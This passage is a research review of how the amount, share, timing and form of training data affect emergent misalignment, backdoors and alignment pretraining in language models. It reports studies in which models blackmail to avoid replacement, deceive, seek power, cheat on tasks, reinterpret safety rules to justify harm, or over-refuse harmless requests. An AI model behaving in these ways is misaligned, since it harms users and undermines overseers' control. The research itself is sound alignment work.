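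They suppressed misalignment much more effectively with the same amount of data by choosing which good examples to include. They compared each candidate answer's probability under an aligned model and several deliberately misaligned models, and kept the answers that were much less probable under the misaligned models. They also dropped refusals, which otherwise dominated the selection and made the models less coherent. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result. In GPT-4.1, examples of the model reporting on itself worked better than generic instruction data at the same proportions, up to a third of the mixture.

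Adding random data may have helped so little because too little was added. Even with the largest additions, bad examples made up at least half of the data, well above the 25 per cent at which Wang and colleagues saw misalignment from health advice. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also added unrelated conversations to bad advice about finance, medicine and sport. Misalignment fell slightly in some cases but persisted, and it depended far more on the subject of the bad advice than on the mixing.

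| Study | Number of bad examples | Share of bad examples | What the design can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | about 59 to 5,900 | always 100% | A minimum count, which depends on the examples and the number of updates |
| Wang and colleagues | rises with the share | up to 100% of 6,000 | A visible threshold, in either count or share |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 600 to 5,400 | 10% to 90% of 6,000 | The same |
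| Kaczér and colleagues | fixed | falls as good data is added | An effect of share, over a narrow range |

Together these studies suggest that a disposition appears when the dataset has enough bad examples to move the model at all and not so many relevant good examples that they outweigh the bad ones. None of the studies tests whether the required share stays constant as the dataset grows. A test could put 1,500 bad examples in datasets of 6,000, 60,000 and 600,000, then repeat the larger two with 15,000 and 150,000 bad examples respectively. If the share determines the outcome, only the runs with 25 per cent bad data should produce the disposition. Researchers would also have to keep the learning rate and the order of the examples constant.

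### Larger models and the same dose

Betley's team found emergent misalignment most reliably in large models, and later studies reached different conclusions about whether small ones are less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 13 models on the same 5,400 examples of insecure code and subtracted the effect of training on secure code. The resulting gap in alignment score grew with model size (a correlation of 0.67). Among 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, only the two that had more than 200 billion parameters and had already been trained as assistants were misaligned in both training runs.

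Much smaller models can also become misaligned. According to Wang and colleagues, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while remaining 99 per cent coherent. Paulo and colleagues' bad-advice data raised misalignment in every model they tried, from 1 to 14 billion parameters. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched from code to reckless medical advice, all 12 models in that experiment became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90.

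The apparent size threshold is therefore specific to insecure code. The form of the examples may explain some of the difference between code and advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that changing the format of prompts, but not their content, can strongly affect how much misalignment the training produces. Test questions that ask for advice are also closer to the bad medical advice than to the bad code.

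These data do show a trend with size, but it is hard to interpret. It depends mostly on a few models above 200 billion parameters, including GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate. Each model also had its own learning rate, set by rule of thumb. Reducing GPT-4o's learning rate to 3 per cent of the default removed about three quarters of its misalignment, so differences in learning rate could explain part of the trend. Because every model trained on the same number of examples, the experiment does not test how the dose should change when the amount of good data grows with the model.

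What a model learned in pretraining may also matter. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, pretrained a small model on an artificial language in which every task had two valid answers, one labelled aligned and the other misaligned. They then taught it to prefer the aligned answers and fine-tuned it on misaligned answers for a single task. For a hard task, a larger share of misaligned answers in pretraining made the later misalignment spread more widely. The labels carry no moral content, so the experiment does not test for malice. It is, however, direct evidence that the share of a behaviour in pretraining can affect how later fine-tuning generalises. It is less clear whether developers can use this to prevent emergent misalignment, since synthetic documents designed for that purpose failed in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026).

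### Do better fixes use more data?

Data can also improve a disposition. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to find training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent proposed a method and its data, then trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It was scored on how much of the gap between the model's original performance and perfect performance the method closed. The score was averaged over several tests in a way that lowered it considerably if the agent neglected one of them.

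The agents proposed 1,601 methods and described each in a short paper. Chen and colleagues extracted the size of the training set from 1,449 of these papers. The median size varied by failure, from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. Within seven of the ten failures, size and score were practically unrelated, with rank correlations between −0.12 and +0.11.

Power seeking was the one clear exception. The worst-scoring tenth of methods used 286 examples on average and the best-scoring tenth used 530, and the rank correlation between score and number of examples was 0.64. Hallucination had a similar correlation (0.66), but the averages were 2,730 and 2,845, a difference too small to matter. For reward hacking, which is exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, the correlation was 0.44 but was based on only 34 methods.

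These figures are observational, because the agents chose the amount of data themselves, along with the training objective, filtering method and learning rate. They may have used more data to make up for weak methods and needed less with strong ones, which would hide a real benefit of adding data. The agents could also see one another's results and copy successful recipes, and the 30-minute limit discouraged very large datasets. As a result, dataset sizes within a failure stayed close together, which makes any relationship hard to detect. Chen and colleagues warn that adding data to a fixed method might still help.

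This analysis cannot establish a scaling law because it does not use a single method, datasets whose sizes differ by factors of ten or more, or models of several sizes. It does show that, at a few hundred to a few thousand examples, the choice of method can matter more than the amount of data. In a separate test on sycophancy, agents that could create their own data but use only ordinary supervised fine-tuning closed at most 4.5 per cent of the gap. Agents free to choose any training objective closed 26.4 per cent, though each condition had only one run.

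Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and its best set, of about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. The agents used a similar range of example counts for models of a few billion parameters, as we would expect if the number needed did not depend on model size. But the early version had already received some supervised training on alignment-relevant data, so the 2,400 examples were not all the relevant data it was trained on.

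## How much data has alignment pretraining used, and what did it achieve?

Chen and colleagues' agents improved finished or nearly finished models with a few thousand examples. Alignment pretraining starts earlier, before the model becomes an assistant, and adds or removes documents about AI behaviour. Researchers have tried amounts from 1 million tokens to billions, but hardly any team has looked for the smallest amount that works. The best-known figure, about one per cent of the corpus, comes from Tice and colleagues, who chose it in advance and tried no other share in pretraining.

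### The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment

The web contains a lot of writing about AI, from film plots in which machines turn on their makers to technical papers on how an AI system might deceive its testers. A model trained on this text learns what people expect of AI systems, and it may behave that way when a developer later tells it that it is an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner. It depends on out-of-context learning, in which a model applies a statement from its training data in situations very different from the original text.

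To test the hypothesis, Tice and colleagues compared 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in the text about AI they had trained on. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, including a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarise it with the test format. One model trained on the unfiltered text, and another on text with documents about AI removed. Two more trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

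The keyword filter removed every document that named an AI laboratory or a famous rogue computer from fiction, and every document that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". The team preferred removing too much to removing too little, so the filter also removed articles on software, biology and military affairs. In total it removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, which the team replaced by repeating documents that remained.

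The team based the synthetic documents on the 2,671 test scenarios drawn from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook and had no matching documents. For each of the 2,671, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents included news reports, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction. In many of the aligned documents, the AI considers the misaligned action before rejecting it. One model received the aligned documents and the other the misaligned ones. Each received 5 billion tokens of them in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining, about 1 per cent of each stage.

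The table gives the misalignment rates in per cent, before and after post-training.

| Text about AI in the corpus | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, post-trained | Textbook questions, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Filtered out | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Misaligned examples added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
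| Aligned examples added | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |

Filtering lowered the misalignment rate to 31 or 22 per cent, as the hypothesis predicts. A lack of information about AI systems cannot by itself explain this fall, because random choice would give a rate of 50 per cent. The filtered model may have had little such information, and its answers to personality questions did drift towards random choice.

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. This is evidence of generalisation, though only between similar sets of questions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets in the same two-option format, and both cover the risks that AI safety researchers usually discuss.

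Adding bad examples raised the rate by only 6 points on the article questions and had no effect on the others. This was evidently not because the web's existing text about dangerous AI had already brought the models to a ceiling. In models that received misaligned documents only late in training, the rates rose to between 60 and 74 per cent.

### One per cent of the corpus, a tenth of the text about AI

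A dose of 5.5 billion tokens is about 13,000 times the 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues used to implant a backdoor. The model trained on about two million tokens for a single scenario, roughly five times as many as they used in total.

Although good examples were rare in the corpus as a whole, they were common in the text about AI. The filter removed about 46.5 billion tokens from the pretraining corpus. If that was nearly all the text about AI, the 5 billion added tokens made up about a tenth of what the model read on the subject. The true share is probably higher, because the filter also caught unrelated articles.

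The team also added aligned documents to the filtered corpus. In base models, the same amount of aligned text had a larger effect with less competing text. The misalignment rate on the article questions was 4 per cent with the filtered corpus and 9 per cent with the unfiltered one. After post-training the advantage was gone, and the rate was 15.6 per cent with the filtered corpus and 13.2 per cent with the unfiltered one. Both models received the same amount of aligned text, so the experiment doesn't show whether filtering reduces the amount needed.

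Much of the synthetic data was probably redundant. The models trained on batches of about 4.2 million tokens, and each batch held about 42,000 synthetic tokens, or nearly 60 documents, for more than 130,000 updates. In Souly and colleagues' Pythia runs, each example had less effect when batches contained more such examples. Tice and colleagues tested their models every 2,000 updates in midtraining, and the rates usually settled early in that stage. The first test came after only about 84 million synthetic tokens. Tice and colleagues infer that much less data might have produced similar results, but they did not test this.

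### What post-training left

All the models went through the same post-training, with two passes over 2.15 million conversations (about 4 billion tokens) and then preference training on 270,000 pairs of answers. The gap between the baseline and the model trained with aligned documents shrank from 36 percentage points to 22 on the article questions.

Post-training improved the baseline and slightly worsened the model with aligned documents, from 9 to 13 per cent. Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety examples in post-training dealt with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and contained little about deception or the pursuit of power. When they told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless assistants, the rates fell to 34 per cent for the baseline and 9 per cent for the model with aligned documents.

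The improvement looks larger because the baseline was weak by current standards. The team gave the same test to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which was trained on far more text. It chose the misaligned action on 15 per cent of the article questions, about as often as the models trained with aligned documents. The comparison doesn't show which part of Olmo 3's training was responsible, but it does show that a model can reach this score without 5.5 billion tokens written for the purpose. The test therefore leaves little room to measure what the method would add to a better-trained model.

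### An eleventh of the dose, added late

A developer would save a lot of computing if the documents worked when added to an existing base model. Tice and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, each with 500 million tokens of aligned documents. In one, they mixed the documents into midtraining only. In the other, they added a short stage after midtraining that combined the documents with 500 million tokens repeated from midtraining. The table gives the misalignment rates on the article questions in per cent.

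| When the model trained on aligned documents | Aligned tokens | Base model | Post-trained | Post-trained, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| In midtraining only | 500 million | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| In a short stage after midtraining | 500 million | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

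In base models, the smaller dose of aligned documents, given in an extra late stage, had the larger effect. This fits the expectation that the effects of late documents have less time to fade. But post-training undid more of the smaller dose's effect. The rate rose by 14 points in the model with the extra stage and by 4 points in the model trained on aligned documents throughout. The final rates were close, at 15.2 and 13.2 per cent respectively.

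Midtraining alone did less well. Tice and colleagues say that it captures most of the benefit, and it captured about four fifths with the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that instruction it captured half, and only about 40 per cent on the textbook questions. The extra stage captured about 90 per cent of the benefit on the article questions, although it used only about 240 updates, compared with nearly 12,000 for midtraining.

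The comparison changes the number of tokens, their share of the training stage and their timing all at once, so it cannot show that either the number or the share of tokens needed is constant. The late dose was about 0.09 per cent of all the base models' training data, and the full dose was 1 per cent. If only the overall share or only the number of tokens mattered, the late dose should have worked far less well than the full dose. Timing must have made up for some of the difference in dose, unless 500 million tokens was already more than enough.

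All these figures come from a single training run per model. The team gives standard errors of about one to two points for the post-trained models, but these measure the variation between eight wordings of the questions, not how much the result would change if the same model were trained again. A difference of 2 points between two models could easily be chance.

### Stories about good machines

The team also tried different documents in midtraining, using models pretrained on the filtered corpus. One set was 5,219 works of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI character, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. It totaled 881 million tokens, nearly twice as many as the scenario documents. A second set, of about 346 million tokens, had 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity with an invented name. Both did much worse than the scenario documents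 at lowering the misalignment rate.

When the prompt told the model to be the invented entity, the stories about that entity did lower its misalignment rate below that of the unfiltered baseline. The model had apparently learned something about one character without applying it to AI assistants in general.

Tice and colleagues offer several explanations. The scenario documents resemble the test questions, which may account for most of the difference. Most of the words in the stories describe plot, scenery and other characters, so each token contains less about how an AI should behave. A 6.9-billion-parameter model may also be unable to generalize from a story about a kind companion on a raft to a decision about copying its own weights. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the scenario documents and the stories differ in subject, length and style.

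Whichever is right, the total number of tokens is a poor guide to the effect. Counting documents would not help either, since there are more than twenty times as many stories as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. Doses are comparable between studies only when the documents are about equally dense and equally close to the behaviour being measured. Chen and colleagues' comparison of training methods also supports this.

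The scenario documents also had a narrow effect on personality. On a standard questionnaire, base models trained with aligned documents scored lower than the baseline on manipulativeness and psychopathy, but their scores for traits such as extraversion and openness barely changed. Post-training removed most of the differences in the darker traits. An amount of data that sharply changes how a model answers questions about deception and shutdown may leave the rest of its character unchanged.

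### The cost in ability

Alignment pretraining slightly lowered the models' average score on seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. The post-trained baseline averaged 49 per cent, the model with aligned documents throughout 45 per cent, and the two with late documents 47 per cent.

Some scores fell by more than the average. With aligned documents throughout training, accuracy fell from 85 to 74 per cent on a test of easy science questions, from 35 to 30 per cent on a mathematics test and from 66 to 55 per cent on a test of physical common sense, where guessing gives 50. The models given the documents late in training kept most of their science score but lost 6 points on a broad test of knowledge. On physical common sense, the model given them in midtraining scored 58 per cent and the one with the extra stage scored 63. No other score moved by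 more than 2 points.

Tice and colleagues suggest two reasons for the losses that are unrelated to the documents' subject. Other researchers had tuned the web corpus for several of these tests, so almost any addition would move it away from the best mixture. The model that received documents throughout training also saw its data in a different order. The team did not repeat its training runs, so it could not say how much scores vary by chance. The losses are small, but they would matter to a developer competing over differences of a few points, and using fewer documents might avoid them.

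### The same documents, early or late

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested timing more cleanly in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* by keeping the amount of added data the same. They inserted a short comment into about 10 per cent of the documents in a web corpus. Harmful and harmless documents each made up half of the tokens in this selection. In each comment, an AI assistant reflects in the first person on the text so far, following a written constitution of values. The comments averaged 53 tokens and totalled 2.7 billion, or 0.55 per cent of the 500-billion-token corpus, about half the share that Tice and colleagues used.

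One model began training on the comments at the start of pretraining. Another trained on the same comments only in the last stage, when the team showed it the annotated documents again but computed the loss only on the comments. Both models therefore learned from the same tokens. All the models then went through the same fine-tuning, in which the assistant's answers contained similar reflections.

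Among models with 3 billion parameters, the one that started early followed the constitution better than the one that started late. It also chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often in moral dilemmas that the training data had not covered. On these dilemmas, the model that started late did not clearly do better than a model trained without any comments. But it resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests, at least as well as the model that started early.

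This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each document shifts the model by a fixed amount that then fades, because late documents should then have the stronger effect. The learning rate may be part of the explanation. In Minder and colleagues' last stage, the learning rate fell towards zero, so each update was small. Tice and colleagues raised the rate again at the start of midtraining and of the extra stage, which gave their late documents more influence. Their scenario documents were also much more similar to the test questions than Minder and colleagues' comments were to the dilemmas.

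The advantage of starting early grew with scale. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, it was only about 4 points on the dilemmas. The larger model had both more parameters and five times as much training text, so either could be responsible. If the comments made up the same share of the text at both scales, their number also grew about fivefold, and something other than their share must have contributed to the larger gain. Two scales, with one run of each model, are too few to fit a trend.

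Most of the gain on the dilemmas disappeared when the assistant's answers in fine-tuning did not resemble the comments from pretraining. In the smaller model, comments in the third person and plain summaries of the document barely improved adherence to the constitution, even though they were in the same documents.

### Rewriting harmful text, and when to start

Researchers can also rewrite bad examples instead of adding good ones. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to turn harmful web pages into versions that explain the risks, producing more than 100 billion tokens, about 18 times the largest dose in Tice and colleagues' experiments. The researchers aimed to keep the information in the harmful pages while making every sentence safe to read by itself.

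In a 2023 precursor to this approach, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into the pretraining of much smaller models, with about 100 million parameters. These models produced less toxic text than models that learned the preferences in fine-tuning.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the rewritten pages to study timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Each model began with safe text only. Three models also received the rewritten pages and example refusals, either from the start, after 20 per cent of the tokens or after 60 per cent. A fourth never received them. The model that received this material after 60 per cent of the tokens therefore trained on much less safety data than the one that received it from the start.

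With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20 or 60 per cent complied least often with harmful requests, both before and after fine-tuning as assistants. The base model trained only on safe text complied most often. More safety data did not make the models safer in this comparison, though the gradual start may itself have helped. But the model that started at the beginning refused fewer harmless requests and had the highest average score on standard tests, 37.2 per cent compared with 35.6 to 36.7 for the rest.

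The team had inserted a marker at random points in harmful pages, so the models learned to predict it when a text was turning harmful. While a model generated an answer, software could then discard any continuation that made the marker likely. This different way of generating text worked best in models that had trained with the marker from the beginning, so the best time to start depends on how a developer plans to use the model.

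Large amounts of rewritten text can also make a model too cautious. Minder and colleagues found that the published model from *Safety Pretraining* refused 33 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 14 to 17 per cent for their own small models. Fine-tuning it on their data cut this to 17 per cent, but the model then complied with harmful requests more often.

### When some bad text helps

A model that has never encountered bad behaviour may be harder to teach to avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this with toxic language. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The posts made up from 0 to 25 per cent of the corpus in five-point steps, and the team trained two models at each step.

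The more toxic text a base model had trained on, the more toxic its own writing was. The researchers then steered the models by shifting their internal activity away from toxicity as they wrote. As the share of 4chan posts in the training data rose, the steered models became less toxic up to a point and then more toxic again, so the models trained on a moderate amount of toxic text were the easiest to correct.

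A small artificial experiment suggests why. When a concept is rare in the training data, a network tends to store it in the same internal direction as other concepts, so suppressing it disturbs them too. With more examples, the concept gets a more distinct direction. Simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of Olmo models that had trained on 4chan posts.

Because the amount of clean text was fixed, the number of toxic documents and their share of the corpus rose together, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the best level depends on the number or the share. Li and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is deliberately extreme. The corpus was also tiny by modern standards, so the best share could be quite different for a large model.

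In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the model that trained on misaligned documents throughout ended post-training with a lower misalignment rate than the baseline, 27 compared with 35 per cent on the article questions. They suggest that early exposure made the behaviour easier for post-training to correct. But the models that trained on 500 million tokens of misaligned documents late ended at 45 and 46 per cent, above the baseline. Exposure to bad examples therefore does not always help, and when it does, it may need to come early. These results can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity, because the model that trained on misaligned documents throughout also received a dose eleven times larger.

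### A few thousand documents about animals

*Alignment midtraining for animals* used much less data to try to make Llama 3.1 8B more considerate of animal welfare. The researchers trained the model on about 2,700 synthetic documents, roughly 5 million tokens, that describe AI assistants as naturally compassionate and present animal welfare as part of good decision-making. They tested it on 26 questions, such as how a city might move a colony of foxes, and a second model graded each answer on up to 13 points.

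The model scored 77 per cent, compared with 40 per cent when it was trained instead on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs with similar content, though the pairs gave it only a twenty-seventh as many tokens to learn from. The lead over the pairs disappeared after training on 5,000 ordinary conversations. In another comparison, the control was a model trained on documents about urban density. After similar further training, the model trained on animal documents still led by 56 per cent to 45, and it also showed more compassion towards people. A small amount of data can therefore have a measurable lasting effect, though a much smaller one than the first result suggests.

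The scores should be read with some caution, because the test partly measures how well a model answers questions. The base model scored 10 per cent before fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning that did not focus on animals raised this to between 17 and 20 per cent. No one has yet checked the second model's grades against those of human experts.

The wording of the documents changed the result even when the amount of data stayed the same. Documents that linked compassion to AI assistants worked better than documents that only recommended it. Three language models each wrote 1,000 documents from the same template, and training on each set gave scores of 47, 38 and 37 per cent. Each score comes from a single training run, but the spread is as large as the effect that many studies attribute to the amount of data.

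### Whether frontier models would respond more

The animal study predicts that such documents will have a substantially larger effect in frontier models, by analogy with emergent misalignment, which was much stronger in GPT-4o than in a smaller open model, Qwen 2.5. The team trained models of only one size. The analogy is also weak, since bad medical advice made small models broadly misaligned too.

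Other studies give the forecast some indirect support. Minder and colleagues' gains were larger at the larger of their two scales. Baines and colleagues have since varied the midtraining dose from 1 million to 1 billion tokens in models with 12 to 110 billion parameters, which Tice and colleagues had not done. A 4-billion-parameter model did not respond at any of three doses up to 50 million tokens, so a model may need to reach a certain size before this kind of training affects its choices. But Baines and colleagues taught the rules of an invented trading company, about which the web contains nothing, so their results don't show how the required dose grows with model size when ordinary text has the opposite effect. OpenAI's own experiments also provide evidence against the forecast, because the effects tended to fade during training in reasoning.

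The table shows how little these studies can say about the dose itself.

| Study | Parameters | Tokens aimed at the disposition | Total training text | Did the dose vary by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 500 million or 5.5 billion | about 550 billion | No, timing changed too |
| Minder and colleagues | 3 billion | 2.7 billion | 500 billion | No |
| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion | more with an earlier start | 600 billion | No, timing changed too |
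| Li and colleagues | 1 billion | 0 to about 5.6 billion, toxic | 20 to 26 billion | Yes, in six steps |
| *Alignment midtraining for animals* | 8 billion | about 5 million | added to a finished model | No |

Of the studies in the table, only Li and colleagues varied the amount of data while keeping everything else the same, and only for toxic text in one size of model. Tice and colleagues, citing Souly and colleagues, ask whether a fixed quantity of data is enough to influence a model's alignment prior, and note that their own models are orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial ones. Answering this would require testing several amounts of data at each of several model sizes, with more than one run of each. Tice and colleagues used most of their computing to vary the kind of text, with one model size and one run per condition.

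## Do the effects carry over to larger models and survive reinforcement learning?

Tice and colleagues' main models had 6.9 billion parameters, and their post-training ended with preference training. Commercial models are much larger, and developers also train them with long reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and computer tasks. This stage mostly rewards getting the task right, and few of the tasks concern how an AI system should behave. A disposition learned from documents might survive this stage unchanged, or the model might lose it while learning to earn the reward.

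In 2026 several teams, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, trained larger models on synthetic documents, using from 1 million to 1.8 billion tokens.

### The effect shrinks with distance from the documents

OpenAI came closest to repeating Tice and colleagues' experiment at commercial scale. Its researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and a second copy on the same number of misaligned ones. A third copy got neither. This short training stage used only those documents, with no ordinary text mixed in.

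The team then trained all three copies with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. They left out safety training, which could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. After training, the copies had similar scores on science and programming tests.

On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the copy trained on aligned documents chose the aligned action most often and the copy trained on misaligned documents least often, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study because all three copies chose the aligned action far more often than Tice and colleagues' models did. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions, which are a little less similar to the documents.

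Seven conversational tests were even further from the training material. They measured, for example, whether the model follows OpenAI's published rules, whether it deceives users in conversations taken from real ChatGPT traffic, and whether it blackmails someone to avoid being replaced. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the seven. The aligned-document model did better on blackmail, and the misaligned-document model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both matched or beat the model trained without the documents on every test. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the subject of alignment more prominent in the model, however the AI in them behaved.

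In tests of agents, the three copies' average scores no longer differed significantly. Some tests gave the model a chance to break rules in secret, and others set programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The copy with aligned documents scored best on two of the tests and worst on another.

OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may be too few. That is about 800 times the dose Souly and colleagues used to implant a backdoor, and about two thirds of what Tice and colleagues used in midtraining. It was also enough to change the answers to the multiple-choice questions. Changing a model's behaviour as an agent may take much more of the same text than changing its answers to questions about AI. The documents may instead have been the wrong kind, in which case more of them would not help. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because it used only one dose and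 one run for each copy.

Baines and colleagues found a similar limit with their invented trading charter. Their documents covered all seven of its clauses, but the later fine-tuning gave examples of only five. Every model learned those five from the examples, with or without the documents. On the other two, 190 million tokens of documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in a 110-billion-parameter model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gain was three times as large in the larger model, which fits the forecast that bigger models respond more. But the two models come from different families, and each figure comes from a single run.

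The same team also invented a dialect of Python and scaled the amount of data in proportion to the number of parameters, up to 200 million tokens for the largest model. Fine-tuning on half of the dialect's rules then made models of every size follow the other half less often, so scaling the data this way did not produce generalisation.

### A model can state a value before it acts on it

Researchers first used synthetic documents to implant beliefs in models. Baines and colleagues credit Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, and Stewart Slocum and colleagues, with showing in 2025 that this works. The newer studies suggest that a model needs less training to state a belief than to act on it.

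The interpretability team at Google DeepMind wrote a short list of desirable traits for Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. The team generated documents, such as emails, forum threads and research papers, from a world in which Gemini has these traits, as well as example conversations in which the assistant shows them. The first models trained on the documents could name the traits when asked for important values, but did not reliably show them in conversation.

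Later versions did better. The documents improved results on most of four safety tests, including long conversations with a simulated patient who has delusions and agent tasks with conflicting goals. The example conversations improved results on all four, and combining the two methods often improved them further. The documents were much better than the conversations at teaching the model to state the traits. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Teaching Claude Why* about the constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. When they rewrote their documents as questions and answers, the model recalled the content less well.

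Google DeepMind did not report how many tokens it used, but its account shows that training can go wrong for reasons other than the amount of data. For weeks the documents produced no benefit and often badly damaged the model's abilities. The team thinks it helped to start from a model fresh from pretraining, to plan how and why each document would show a trait, and to rewrite the drafts critically. It did not test these changes separately.

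Repeated patterns also caused problems. To teach good judgement about when to act, the team wrote conversations in which the assistant asks for clarification of a vague request. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but the pattern was too common in the whole set. The team could also avoid some failures by mixing its conversations with ordinary ones instead of training on them separately afterwards. Both observations fit the evidence from emergent misalignment that a general habit depends on the share of examples that show it.

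### Documents can replace much of the later fine-tuning

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents about different sets of values before fine-tuning them. One set of documents explained a liking for certain cheeses by their low price, and the other by their place in American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable things in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Since the conversations were the same, the documents must have determined what each copy learned from them.

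In the more serious test, a model acts as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm. Li and colleagues wrote a specification about accepting replacement, trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on documents about the specification, and then fine-tuned them on simple conversations. The misalignment rate fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in the other. Fine-tuning that also trained the models' written reasoning, but without the documents, left rates of 48 and 14 per cent. Training on the documents alone also did much worse than the combination.

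To see how documents and fine-tuning examples trade off, the team held the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Adding the documents let the older Qwen model reach a comparable result with about 40 times less fine-tuning data. The newer one needed about 60 times less, or 10 times less when the examples included reasoning.

The saving shrank at the largest amounts of fine-tuning data. With enough examples that included reasoning, the newer model had almost no misalignment even without documents, so the test could not show whether documents still helped. Li and colleagues say this suggests the benefit might not survive heavy reasoning training. The sweep used one run per setting and varied only the fine-tuning data, so it does not show how many document tokens the method needs or whether a larger model would need more.

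The content of the documents also mattered when the amount of data was fixed. Li and colleagues compared a specification that only stated five rules with two longer ones, one that explained the reasons for the rules and one that split them into many narrower rules. They tracked how often a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify harm, among other failures. In the older Qwen model, this rate fell from 20 per cent with the rules alone to 12 per cent with narrower rules and 2 per cent with reasons.

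Kutasov and colleagues found similar differences in quality between sets of example conversations used to train Claude Sonnet 4. Training on about 30 million tokens in which the assistant declined to misbehave in situations much like the test cut the misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with 85 million such tokens it fell to about 1 per cent. A set of only 3 million tokens, in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, achieved the same rate although it looked nothing like the test.

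The small set's results depended on Claude rewriting each answer to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent, 19 times as high as with it. Both this difference and the 28-fold difference in tokens between two sets with equal results are larger than the effect of model size in any of these studies.

### More tokens are not always better

Only two of the teams tested a wide range of document amounts in large models. Baines and colleagues trained models on up to a billion tokens of documents, then fine-tuned them on examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two goals later conflicted, a 110-billion-parameter model trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time. A copy trained on documents about profit chose profit 92 per cent of the time.

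Larger doses strengthened these preferences only slightly. The form of the documents mattered more. In a 12-billion-parameter model, 50 million tokens raised the rate of charter-following from 22 to 65 per cent when about half of the documents contained worked examples of clerks applying the rules. When the team replaced the worked examples with general descriptions and used the same number of tokens, the rate reached only 37 per cent.

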